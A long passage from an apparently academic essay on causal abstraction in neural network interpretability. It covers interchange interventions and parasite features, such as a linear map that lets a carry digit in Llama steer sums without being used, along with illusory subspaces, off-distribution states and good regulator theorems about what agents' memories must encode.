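Huang and colleagues tested these methods on five tasks, including the indirect-object task and questions from a standard knowledge benchmark. They compared the methods with the model's own confidence and with probes on internal states chosen without regard to their causal role. They scored each method by AUC-ROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The causal methods did about as well as confidence scores on familiar inputs and better on altered inputs, where counterfactual simulation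 raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

This is good evidence that variables found with linear maps can be informative about a model beyond the inputs used to find them. It doesn't show that every map that generalizes has found a real variable, and the study didn't test complex maps like those of Sutter and colleagues. Generalizing to new names rules out memorization, but a powerful map trained on enough names might generalize because it has learned the task itself.

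### When two inputs always agree

A match can also mislead on new inputs, even when the map is as simple as possible. Suppose a machine has two sensors that always agree during testing. The first sensor sets a relay, which sets the switch, and nothing reads the second sensor.

A researcher proposes a chain of three variables in which the second sensor sets the relay and the relay sets the switch, but the first sensor actually sets the relay. The model still matches the test results perfectly, because the relay has the same value as the second sensor in every ordinary test, and setting the relay to 0 or 1 changes the switch as predicted. Each variable has its own physical part, so the researcher needs no alignment map. If the first sensor reads 1 and the second reads 0, however, the model predicts that the relay will be 0, and it will be 1.

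Stating that the model applies only when the sensors agree would prevent the false prediction. But someone using the model to decide which sensor to repair would still get the wrong answer, even if the sensors kept agreeing. Changing one sensor at a time would expose the mistake, but only because this creates inputs outside the original set.

More testing helps, but no set of tested inputs can guarantee how a system will behave on an untested one. For any system, one can build another that behaves the same on every tested input but has an extra rule that changes its behavior on one untested input. An abstraction that passes every test on both systems can be right about at most one of them on that input.

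Extending a result to new inputs therefore requires an assumption, for example that the system has no arbitrary exceptions of this kind. This assumption has some support for trained networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite evidence that networks tend to learn solutions with short descriptions, and an extra rule for a single input would make the description longer. But the relay example contains no arbitrary exception, and its true account is as simple as the false one, so we can distinguish the two accounts only by varying the two sensors separately.

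### Control and explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion. If an explanation must specify what would happen under interventions, then even a strange map qualifies. It specifies how to change the network so that the outcome follows the algorithm, and it allows each variable to be set separately. They suggest reading the proof as a recipe for control, although following it may be impossible in practice.

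They also compare the theorem to results like Conant and Ashby's on good regulators. In those results, a system's success implies that it must contain a certain structure, however complicated the correspondence. The comparison weakens the case for the test as much as it supports it. If every network that solves a task implements every suitable algorithm, finding that one network implements one of them adds nothing to what we already knew from its behavior.

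The theorem also revives Putnam's objection that almost any object implements almost any computation. Chalmers answered that objection by requiring the object's causal structure to match the computation's. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider the new result an even stronger triviality argument, because the correspondence now holds under interventions and the computation can still be almost anything.

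They are still inclined to accept abstraction-under-translation as sufficient for implementation, and to treat explanation as a further question. On this view, their circuit that computes its final answer directly from all four inputs implements the equality procedure, even if the procedure is a poor explanation of the circuit's success.

They doubt that anyone could ask for more than a causal match for one fixed system with precisely defined behavior. But researchers usually want more, because they observe only a small part of a system's behavior, they may want to know how it will change with further training, and the task itself often has no exact boundary. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she does this by comparing the two relations, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. That prediction holds only if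 the new pair affects the same internal variable as the old ones. There is little reason to expect this if the variable exists only under a complicated map.

This division between implementation and explanation is coherent, but it makes "implements" mean much less than most researchers intend. It also counts control over the network's output in the map's favor even when the network does little of the computation. In the two-unit XOR example, an experimenter can make the network's answer follow the algorithm, but only by computing the answer first and writing it into the first unit. In the Othello edits, by contrast, the experimenters changed only a square's label, and the network still had to compute the legal moves.

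For a claim about a world-model variable, it therefore matters how much of the computation after an intervention is done by the network rather than by the fitted map. One way to check is to fit the map on one task and use it in another, much as Feucht and colleagues copied states from calendar questions into sums. A map fitted only to calendar questions cannot already contain the answers to sums.

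## A carry digit that can be controlled but is not used

Limiting a map's complexity would exclude the lookup map, but much simpler maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues show that a linear map can let an experimenter control a network's answer through a variable that the network does not use to produce it. Their main example is the carry digit in two-digit addition.

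### A gender that seems to control a verb

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, not gender. Suppose someone claims that a language model follows a rule that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". A good test should reject this claim. The test sentences all have singular subjects, such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", and the model correctly continues both with "is".

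Suppose the model's internal state consists of two values, (gender, number). Gender is −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. Number is −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural, and the model produces a plural verb if number is above 0. Gender has no effect on the verb, although the model may need it to select between "he" and "she".

The base, "the man", is (−1, −0.5), and the source, "the woman", is (1, −0.5). Swapping gender alone gives (1, −0.5), and the verb stays singular. But a search like DAS may settle on the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. Along this diagonal the two states are 2/√2 apart, so the swap adds (1, 1) to the base:

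(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5).

The value is now above 0, so the model outputs "are". Both nouns are singular, so the plural cannot have come from the source. The diagonal has turned a difference in gender into a change in grammatical number.

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Model's verb | Verb under the false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | man | (−1, −0.5) | is | is |
| man | woman | (0, 0.5) | are | are |
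| woman | man | (0, −1.5) | is | is |
| woman | woman | (1, −0.5) | is | are |

The last row shows that the rule is false, because the model says "is" after feminine subjects and swapping one feminine state for another changes nothing. However, Sutter and colleagues count "no change" as the correct result when both subjects have the same gender, so all four swaps pass. This scoring tests whether a swap has the predicted effect, but not whether the rule gives the model's ordinary answers. The agreement example is therefore not an exact abstraction. Addition avoids this problem because the model almost always gives the right sum without any intervention.

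### When such a map exists

Sutter and colleagues call a direction discriminative if it separates two classes of input, and steering if moving along it changes the output in a predictable way. A parasite feature links a discriminative direction to a steering direction that has nothing to do with it in the model's own computation. They prove that an invertible linear map can create such a link under three conditions:

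- Some direction separates the two classes of input with a clear gap.
- Another direction controls the output, so that a state far enough to one side always gives one result and a state far enough to the other side gives the other.
- The gap between the classes is large compared with the variation within each class, and ordinary states do not lie too close to the points where the output changes.

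The last condition is needed because one map has to handle every swap. A linear map can read a difference along one direction, r, and write it along another, w. If b and s are the base and source states, the swap produces

b + (r · (s − b)) w.

In the example, let r read gender and let w be (1, k). Swapping "woman" into "man" then raises the number by 2k, so k must exceed 0.25 to make the verb plural. If gender values varied by up to 0.4 within each class, a swap within a class would change the number by up to 0.4k, so k would have to stay below 1.25 to keep the verb unchanged. Any k between 0.25 and 1.25 would meet both conditions.

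A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify a small difference in this way. Sutter and colleagues give stricter conditions for rotations, which require the classes to be further apart. The diagonal in the example is a rotation, so a carry digit can be controlled without being used even with the maps that DAS normally uses.

None of these conditions requires the model itself to connect the two directions. Sutter and colleagues admit that it is hard to define when two directions are unrelated. One sign they suggest is that the features have no connection in the training data, as with gender and verb number. Another is that moving along one direction does not shift the boundary that the other sets.

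A test of the false agreement rule in Pythia-1B used a map that rotates the whole internal state and then applies a further linear transformation to just two dimensions. Swapping one of those two dimensions had a strong effect on the verb, stronger than with a plain rotation. The same was true in Qwen2-1.5B. In GPT-2 Medium the two kinds of map did about equally well, possibly because plain rotations find parasite features there too.

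Another experiment used prompts such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is". The adjectives should determine the answer, but the researchers trained a map to make entertainment nouns favor "positive" and food nouns favor "negative". On nouns and adjectives that were not in the training data, swaps between the two kinds of noun multiplied the probability of the intended word relative to the other by about 37. Testing on new words therefore does not reveal the problem with this map, although testing on new names did reveal the overfitted maps in the Pythia experiments.

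### Carrying the one

The addition task comes from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. Its high-level model adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately. A carry variable is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise, and the model adds it to the sum of the tens digits. When the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's carry of 1 with the source's carry of 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

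Mueller and colleagues propose this procedure as a hypothesis and note that a language model's concepts may differ from those a person would use for the same task. With DAS, the carry variable matched Llama-3.1-8B on 65% of swaps in the best layer and 54% on average across layers. For comparison, a variable for the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions reached 84% in the same model's best layer.

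Either Llama stores the carry in a form that DAS can't isolate, or it has no carry variable at that point. A benchmark that ranks methods by score encourages researchers to assume the first and try more powerful maps. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on this benchmark, reports that methods with non-linear components were substantially better at locating variables. The score alone cannot show whether such a method has found the variable or built a substitute for it.

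Sutter and colleagues trained their slightly extended rotation on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 others. In one example, the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which does not. After the swap, Llama should answer 81. In layer 20, swaps of this kind succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, which meets the usual standard for having found the carry.

Removing the two dimensions from the internal state lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions instead left it at 99.12% on average. If all last digits are equally likely, 45% of sums need a carry, so a model that relied on these dimensions for the carry should have got roughly half its sums wrong without them.

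The researchers also trained maps to use the same distinction between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by each number from 1 to 9. Each of these maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Carrying a one never changes a sum by 3, for example, so success at changing the answer by 10 is little evidence that Llama connects the carry to the tens digit.

Feucht and colleagues' results suggest an explanation. Layer 18 does most of the adding in this model, so the internal state at layer 20 may contain a nearly finished sum and a trace of whether the addition involved a carry. A map can use this trace to move the sum by any amount the map was trained to produce. Llama could still have a real carry variable in an earlier layer or in a non-linear form.

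### Mapping the outputs

To see how the map worked, Sutter and colleagues charted its two dimensions. For each point, they took a random prompt from the test set, moved the model's internal state for that prompt to the point, and recorded how much the answer changed.

Sums with and without a carry formed separate clusters along one diagonal of the chart, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer did not change. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay at opposite ends of the other diagonal.

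Suppose sums with a carry are at (1, −1) and sums without one are at (−1, 1). Copying only the first coordinate from a sum without a carry into one with a carry gives (−1, −1), at the end of the chart where the answer falls by 10, so 91 becomes 81. Copying both coordinates gives (−1, 1), where sums without a carry normally lie, and the answer stays at 91. Copying the first coordinate alone therefore changes the answer only because it combines coordinates from two different states.

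In the chart for ordinary number agreement in Pythia, by contrast, each prompt lay in the region that produces verbs matching its subject in number. The same direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output. If the carry worked this way, moving a sum without a carry to where sums with a carry normally lie would add 10 to the answer.

### Why removal is not conclusive

Removing a part that a model uses does not always harm its performance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model can cause another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to produce such backups.

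McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task of choosing between two names. They removed three attention heads (units that move information between tokens) that normally copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Some later heads that had contributed little then began to promote that name. Two heads that normally suppress it accounted for 39% of the recovery. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examines this kind of compensation further.

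Llama might therefore use the two dimensions for the carry and recover the carry from elsewhere when they are removed. Such a backup would have to restore nearly every carry, yet do nothing when a swap gives the carry the wrong value. This is possible because a swap supplies a value and removal does not, so Sutter and colleagues treat the small drop in accuracy as strong evidence but not proof. A backup would not explain why the same distinction can change a sum by 3.

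Removal can also make an unused direction seem essential. Consider a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, output = 2h2 + h3.

Only h3 carries the signal. Removing just the diagonal direction between h1 and h2 changes their values to x/2 and −x/2, so the output becomes 0 for every input, but removing h1 and h2 entirely leaves the output at x. A removal test for a parasite feature therefore has to cover both directions the map connects, as the test in the addition study did.

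### The dispute over illusory subspaces

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses this three-unit network to illustrate a related problem. Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the diagonal between h1 and h2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source's output even though h3 has not changed. The swap uses the difference in h1, which is disconnected from the output, to change h2, which is dormant because it is 0 on every ordinary input.

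Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the feed-forward block of layer 8 and one in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A score above 100% means the average preference reversed.

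| What the swap replaced | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that later layers cannot read. Replacing the whole block's state did not weaken the preference. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They concluded that the block probably plays no real part in the task, and recommended searching in the residual stream, which all information at that position must pass through.

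Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the term "illusion". Ordinary internal states usually have some component that later layers ignore, so a variable's direction can include such a component and still be real. They calculated that even h3, the unit that carries the signal, would fail the test in the middle row of the table. If the swap leaves out h3's disconnected part, the output changes from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

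That figure depends on whether the remaining direction keeps its shortened length. If we restore it to full length, as Makelov and colleagues' description of the test implies, the swap gives 5 again, but so does the misleading diagonal. If we keep the shortened lengths, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect and h3 only 20%. Either way, the test does not identify the real variable in this network, which supports the objection.

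Wu and colleagues also doubted that there was anything to explain in the feed-forward block, because the 46.7% reduction in preference changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference drops by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so a shift of this size from one of them matters. Both groups found a much stronger match in the residual stream, where swaps changed the answer in at least 70% of cases.

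Their disagreement does not resolve the problem of parasite features. Sutter and colleagues found theirs in the residual stream, so searching there does not guard against them. The model also uses gender to choose pronouns, so discarding what later layers ignore would not remove it. The mistake is combining gender with verb number, whether or not either direction is active in normal use.

### States the network never visits

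The swap in the gender example produced (0, 0.5), but no noun in the example has a gender of 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han and colleagues, shows that interventions commonly produce such states. If the ordinary states for one class fill a circle of radius r, swapping one coordinate between two of them can produce a state r√2 from the center. Swapping coordinates between all pairs of states always produces some states outside the ordinary range, unless that range is a box aligned with the swapped coordinates. In practice, three common methods, including a version of DAS, produced unusual states.

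A change that later layers ignore doesn't undermine a claim about what those layers compute, though it may matter for other claims. A more worrying case is a small network that answers A if any of three units is active, where the third unit is never active on ordinary inputs. When the researchers took a state from class B and added the average difference between classes A and B, the network answered A as expected, but only because the third unit had switched on.

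The same edit can also have a different effect in another context. In an extended version of the network, a context value above 1 normally produces a third answer, C. After the edit, any value above 0.75 produces C. An experimenter who tested only values below 0.75 would miss this change.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues penalize an alignment map when swapped states are far from the average ordinary state with the intended variable values. On artificial data, the penalty reduced the measured distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%, and the resulting maps worked better on classes left out of the fitting. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty also reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. The researchers caution that a hidden pathway could still be active even when swapped states stay close to ordinary ones.

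A parasite feature can even produce a perfectly ordinary state. In the gender example, let the map read gender and write along (1, 0.5). Swapping "woman" into "man" then gives

(−1, −0.5) + 2 × (1, 0.5) = (1, 0.5),

which is the state for "women". A comparison with all English sentences finds nothing unusual. The fault appears only in a comparison with the sentences in the test, where every feminine subject is singular and has the state (1, −0.5). So it is not enough for a swapped state to occur somewhere. It has to be one that the variable's new value normally goes with.

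### Matching the checks to the faults

The most direct check, which follows from the chart of Llama's outputs, is to copy both connected directions from the source at once, so that neither keeps a value from the base. If the variable is real, the effect should remain. The table compares this check with the other two.

| Check | Diagonal in the three-unit network | Gender, with the linear map | Carry in Llama |
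|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both directions | exposed: output unchanged | unsuitable: removes the real number variable too | exposed, unless the model compensates |
| Compare with ordinary states | exposed: h2 is always 0 | missed, unless the comparison uses only the test sentences | not tested |
| Copy both directions | exposed: output stays at 1 | exposed: verb stays singular | exposed: no change on the chart |

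Removing a variable tests whether the model needs it, but this requires a task that the model already performs, and a backup can hide the damage. Using only ordinary states guards against effects that come from dormant units. Copying both directions tests whether the values that inputs normally produce also steer the output, which a parasite feature's values do not.

This last check also has limits. It works when a map connects a few known directions, as in the two-dimensional chart, but copying a whole layer of Llama from 18 + 11 would carry over the answer 29. The check can also miss real parts whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues considered whether the feed-forward block contains two such parts, which would explain why replacing the whole block had no effect. They thought this unlikely, partly because it would have to happen in so many blocks.

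*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) identifies a related gap in most measures of causal abstraction, which rely on the researcher's choice of relevant variables and never test whether the parts left out are inactive. In the gender example, the false rule leaves out number, so it cannot explain why changing only the number in "the man" from −0.5 to 0.5 changes the verb to "are".

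The Othello results are less exposed to this problem. Nanda and colleagues found the directions for "mine" and "yours" by decoding the board, without fitting them to the results of any edit. The direction that separates the inputs therefore also steers the output, and an accidental link between unrelated directions would be unlikely to produce the right legal moves across a whole board.

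## A regulator that learns its goal late, and what a pass says about modularity

A parasite feature can arise because a search can choose which part of an internal state to swap. Swapping the whole state removes that choice, but in some systems it also makes the test uninformative. These systems receive their observations first and their goal later, so all their information about the world has to pass through memory. They appear in attempts to repair the good regulator theorem.

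### The theorem of 1970

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to show that regulation requires modeling, in brains as well as machines. In their setting, the outcome depends on a system's state and a regulator's action. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, making the outcome as predictable as possible. According to their theorem, the action of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state.

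To see why, suppose that in some state the regulator picks at random between two actions with different outcomes. If the two outcomes have overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. Favoring the action that leads to the likelier outcome might change the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, lowering the entropy to 0.88 bits. So an optimal regulator never picks at random between actions with different outcomes. It may still do so between actions with the same outcome, but this serves no purpose, and the simplest regulator doesn't do it.

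This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. A bigger problem is that "model" here means any function of the state, even a constant one. In the sensor example, if the only outcome that matters is whether the machine is running, a device that always stops it produces an outcome with zero entropy. The device would count as a model of the machine even though it ignores both sensors. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) rejects the theorem's notion of a model for this reason.

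Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. If the regulator instead sees only noisy observations and maximizes expected utility, the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of the posterior, the probabilities of the system's states given the observations. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2025 post, also allows for imperfect observations and for chance in how the outcome depends on state and action. But such a regulator only has to act as if it had computed the posterior, so a table that lists an action for each observation would do just as well.

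### A goal that arrives after the readings

In Wentworth's main result, the regulator has to keep the posterior in memory because its information arrives in two stages. It first makes its observations and stores something about them. It learns which decision it faces only after that, and has to choose using its memory and this later information.

Suppose the operator of the sensor device sets the threshold after the readings have disappeared. Stopping the machine is in effect a bet that W is 1, so the two possible goals are to bet on 1 if its probability exceeds 0.3 and to do so if it exceeds 0.7.

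| Posterior | Best action, threshold 0.3 | Best action, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | bet | bet |
| 0.5 | bet | don't bet |
| 0.06 | don't bet | don't bet |

No two rows are the same, so the memory has to distinguish all three posteriors. If the threshold were always 0.3, 0.94 and 0.5 would require the same action, and the memory could merge them.

The device must store enough information to act optimally, and Wentworth also requires it to store no more than that. The readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) lead to the same posterior, so a minimal memory stores them as the same state. On average, the raw readings contain 1.90 bits of information and the posterior contains 1.58. A device that only faced the threshold 0.3 would need 0.92 bits.

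In general, the set of goals is rich enough if, for any two different posteriors, the best action differs under at least one goal. A minimal optimal memory then corresponds one to one with the posterior. The encoding is arbitrary, so the device could store 0.94 or any other label in its place.

Real agents are neither perfectly optimal nor minimal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, therefore starts from average performance on bets. Suppose an event has probability p, and the agent bets on the less likely side with probability w. Its chance of winning then falls short of the best possible chance by the fraction

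δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m), where m = |p − 1/2|.

For p = 0.8, an agent that bets on the wrong side 10% of the time has a chance of winning 7.5% lower than the best possible. An agent that stays close to the best possible chance on average must therefore usually bet on the right side when the odds are clear, so its memory has to separate histories that call for opposite bets.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent in one of two environments that look alike at some point but require different actions there. They measure how far apart the agent's memories are by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The distance is at least

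1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε / (ργᵗΔ) for each environment.

Here ε limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible value, ρ is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the critical point, γᵗ discounts rewards t steps away, and Δ is the least value a wrong action loses. If the agent always reaches the critical point, discounting is negligible, a wrong action loses 1, and the agent falls at most 0.1 short of the best possible value in each environment, the distance is at least 0.8.

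In ForkWorld, a corridor leads to a fork and the goal specifies which arm to take. In one version, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent has to discover this by trying them. An agent without memory reached the goal 19% of the time, less than the 50% it could get by always committing to an arm. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. When they first reached the fork, a probe could not identify from their internal states which controls they had. After they had tried an arm and come back, its accuracy was at least 97%.

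A recurrent agent was told which controls it had and still succeeded only 78% of the time, so the recurrent agents' remaining failures probably don't come from missing information.

### Swapping the whole memory

We can test the late-goal device by copying its memory from a source run into a base run and checking that the action changes as it would if the belief had changed. A device that always acts optimally is certain to pass this test if memory is the only route from the readings to the action.

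Let f(h) be the memory after history h, and let π be the rule that turns a memory and a goal g into an action. Let b(h) be the posterior, and a\*(b, g) the best action for belief b and goal g. Suppose there is always exactly one best action, and the device takes it:

π(f(h), g) = a\*(b(h), g) for every h and g.

If we replace the memory with the one from another history, h′, the device's action becomes π(f(h′), g). The device would take the same action in an ordinary run with history h′ and goal g, so this action equals a\*(b(h′), g). The high-level model predicts the same action when b(h′) replaces b(h).

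This argument does not depend on the format of the memory. The device could store the posterior, the raw readings or an encrypted copy of them, and all 64 swaps would match without any alignment map. Every swapped run has the same result as some ordinary run, so we learn nothing from the pass beyond the fact that the device behaves well. This remains true if more readings arrive after the swap and the device also acts optimally on longer histories.

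The same reasoning applies to imperfect devices. If a device takes the best action for 95% of the combinations of history and goal, and the swaps draw histories and goals independently, its interchange intervention accuracy is also 95%.

The swap becomes informative when one of the assumptions fails:

- There may be a second route to the action. This is why the half-wired and unwired devices failed some swaps despite behaving perfectly.
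- Two actions may be equally good. At a threshold of 0.5, conflicting readings make betting and not betting equally attractive. A device that stored the raw readings could bet after (1, 0) but not after (0, 1), and a model containing only the belief could not predict this.
- Some combinations may never occur in normal use. If the operator always chose 0.7 after two readings of 1, copying that memory into a run with a threshold of 0.3 would test something new.

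The complete internal state of a recurrent network is a memory of this kind, but the state at one position in a transformer usually isn't, because later positions can also use the states at positions before it.

Richens and colleagues raise a related worry about interpretability research. They argue that testing for a world model by intervening on it and requiring the agent to adapt its behavior comes close to assuming that the agent has a causal world model. The whole-memory swap clearly has this problem, because good behavior already guarantees the result.

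### Reading a model off behavior

If good behavior guarantees the result, a researcher can learn as much without examining the device's internals. After two readings of 1, an optimal device bets at every threshold below 0.94 and at none above it, so the threshold where it stops betting reveals its belief. If the thresholds were just 0.3 and 0.7, the researcher would learn only that the belief is above 0.7.

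Richens and colleagues use this idea to recover an environment's transition probabilities, such as the probability P that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state. They have the agent choose between two goals that both involve taking the action n times from that state. One goal requires the next state to occur at most r times, and the other requires more than r. A good agent pursues whichever goal is more likely to succeed, so as r increases, its choice changes at the median number of occurrences. With ten attempts and P = 0.8, the agent switches at r = 8, which implies that P is between about 0.74 and 0.84.

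For an agent that achieves every goal of up to n steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, the error in this estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and n is 101, we can estimate P to within 0.1 even from the behavior of an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one. But agents that are only good at one-step goals don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that pursues every one-step goal optimally, yet its behavior gives no useful bounds on the probabilities.

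They also tested the method in an environment with 20 states. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Their theorem assumes that the agent can observe the environment's full state. For agents that can't, Yamin and colleagues prove that next-step probabilities can still be decoded from the agent's memory if the memory is good enough to predict the value of a suitable range of bets on the next state, though this premise already contains most of the conclusion. In ForkWorld, a decoder that used a recurrent agent's memory mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common state.

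A model extracted from behavior shows what information the agent's policy contains, but Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. A table listing an action for every goal and history would yield the same extracted model. Researchers have to look inside the agent and swap only part of its memory to find out where a belief is stored or whether it is separate from other beliefs.

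### Two machines and nine beliefs

Suppose the device watches two machines whose faults are independent, and each machine has its own two sensors. The operator later asks for a bet on one machine, at a threshold of 0.3 or 0.7. There are three possible beliefs about each machine, so nine joint beliefs are possible.

A factored memory stores the beliefs about the two machines in two registers, one for each machine. A one-hot memory uses nine units, with one set to 1 and the others to 0. We can arrange the units in a grid, with a row for each belief about machine 1 and a column for each belief about machine 2. To choose an action, a device with this memory finds the unit with the largest value and uses the beliefs for that unit's row and column.

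Swapping the whole memory works for both devices. To swap only the belief about machine 1, an experimenter can copy one register of the factored memory. The one-hot memory has no group of units that belongs to machine 1 alone, so the experimenter might try swapping the average of each row, which depends only on the belief about machine 1.

Let the base beliefs be 0.06 for machine 1 and 0.94 for machine 2, and let the source belief about machine 1 be 0.94. Replacing the row averages gives these values:

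| Belief about machine 1 | Machine 2: 0.06 | Machine 2: 0.5 | Machine 2: 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | −1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The largest value, 2/3, is still at the old state, so the device acts as if its belief had not changed.

No other linear swap produces exactly the right code. If the source and base agree about machine 1, the swap should change nothing, so the change a linear swap makes can depend only on the old and new beliefs about machine 1. But which units need to change also depends on the belief about machine 2.

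Whether the wrong code matters depends on how the device reads it. If the device added up the values in each row and column instead of finding the largest, it would correctly read 0.94 for both machines, because the bottom row and the right-hand column in the table each add up to 1 and the others add up to 0. This wouldn't help with every goal. If the operator could ask for a bet that both machines have broken down, the device might multiply each unit's value by the probability of a double fault and add up the results. After the swap it would get 0.50 instead of the correct 0.89.

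If any alignment map is allowed, the one-hot memory always passes. The map converts the active unit into a row and a column, the experimenter replaces the row, and the inverse map activates the right unit. A pass with such a map therefore doesn't distinguish the two memories. A test with a linear map can distinguish them, but its result also depends on what the device does with the values it reads.

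### What merged histories rule out

The any-algorithm theorem of Sutter and colleagues assumes that no two inputs share an internal state. A minimal memory violates this assumption. The readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same memory state, so no map from that state, however complicated, can recover which sensor read 1.

This rules out algorithms that need the lost information. One such algorithm stores both readings separately and applies Bayes' rule once the goal arrives. Replacing its first reading with a 1 leaves the belief at 0.5 if the base readings were (1, 0), but raises it to 0.94 if they were (0, 1). At a threshold of 0.7, these beliefs lead to different actions. The device's memory is the same in both cases, so any swap from the same source has the same effect, and the device can match the algorithm in at most one of them.

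Algorithms that use only the belief remain possible, whether they store it as a probability, as odds or as a count of readings. If the memory consists of real-valued units with many unused states, the theorem's construction still seems to work for these algorithms, with beliefs in place of inputs. But if the memory has exactly three states, a map has no unused states in which to encode answers, and the only possible re-descriptions are the six ways of relabeling the states.

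### Separate settings, parts and mechanisms

The wired sensor device had separate settings, separate parts and separate mechanisms, but a system can have some of these without the others, as a comparison of four systems shows. The "shared calculator" is a factored memory in which one circuit computes both posteriors in turn and writes them to the two registers. The last column describes the circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard call M\*, which computes its final answer directly from all four inputs.

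| | Two registers, separate calculators | Two registers, shared calculator | One-hot memory | M\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An experimenter can set each variable alone, given a free map | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Each variable has its own part | yes | yes | no | no |
| Each variable has its own mechanism | yes | no | no | no |

A pass with a free map establishes only the kind of modularity in the first row. Geiger and colleagues build this kind into their definition of a translation, and it is easy to obtain. Nine memory states can be arranged in a three-by-three grid in 5,040 ways, if we ignore the order of the rows and columns and treat swapping rows with columns as no change. Each arrangement defines two variables that an experimenter can set separately. Only one arrangement has one variable that depends solely on machine 1's sensors and another that depends solely on machine 2's. Adding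 these dependencies to the high-level model therefore singles out the two beliefs, though the factored and one-hot memories both still pass.

In the translation of M\*, B1 is D1, and B2 is 1 when D1 and D2 are equal. Suppose B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so D1 is 1 and D2 is 0. Setting B1 to 0 while keeping B2 at 0 requires changing D1 to 0 and D2 to 1. But D2 is the answer, so the experimenter also has to write in the new answer.

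Because of this, Geiger and colleagues conclude that no set of the circuit's states can represent "the two shapes are the same". The only candidate for representing it is the operation that sets B1. They argue that B1 still meets Harding's conditions of information, use and possible misrepresentation. The circuit can pass the swap test, but no separate part of it corresponds to B2, and no later step compares B2 with B1.

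A match shows that variables have separate parts only if it uses separate groups of the system's own units, or a re-description that keeps such groups apart. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, determine which re-descriptions keep them apart. They start from an internal state divided into blocks, with one high-level variable computed from each. Recoding the contents of each block and rearranging the units preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks. Any other invertible re-description breaks at least one of these abstractions, though it may preserve others.

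One of their examples, which closely resembles M\*, replaces two bits, x1 and x2, with y1 = x1 XOR x2 and y2 = x2. The re-described system is still an exact transformation of the original, but reading x1 now requires both new bits. Setting x1 to 0 means copying y2 into y1, so the operation depends on the current state.

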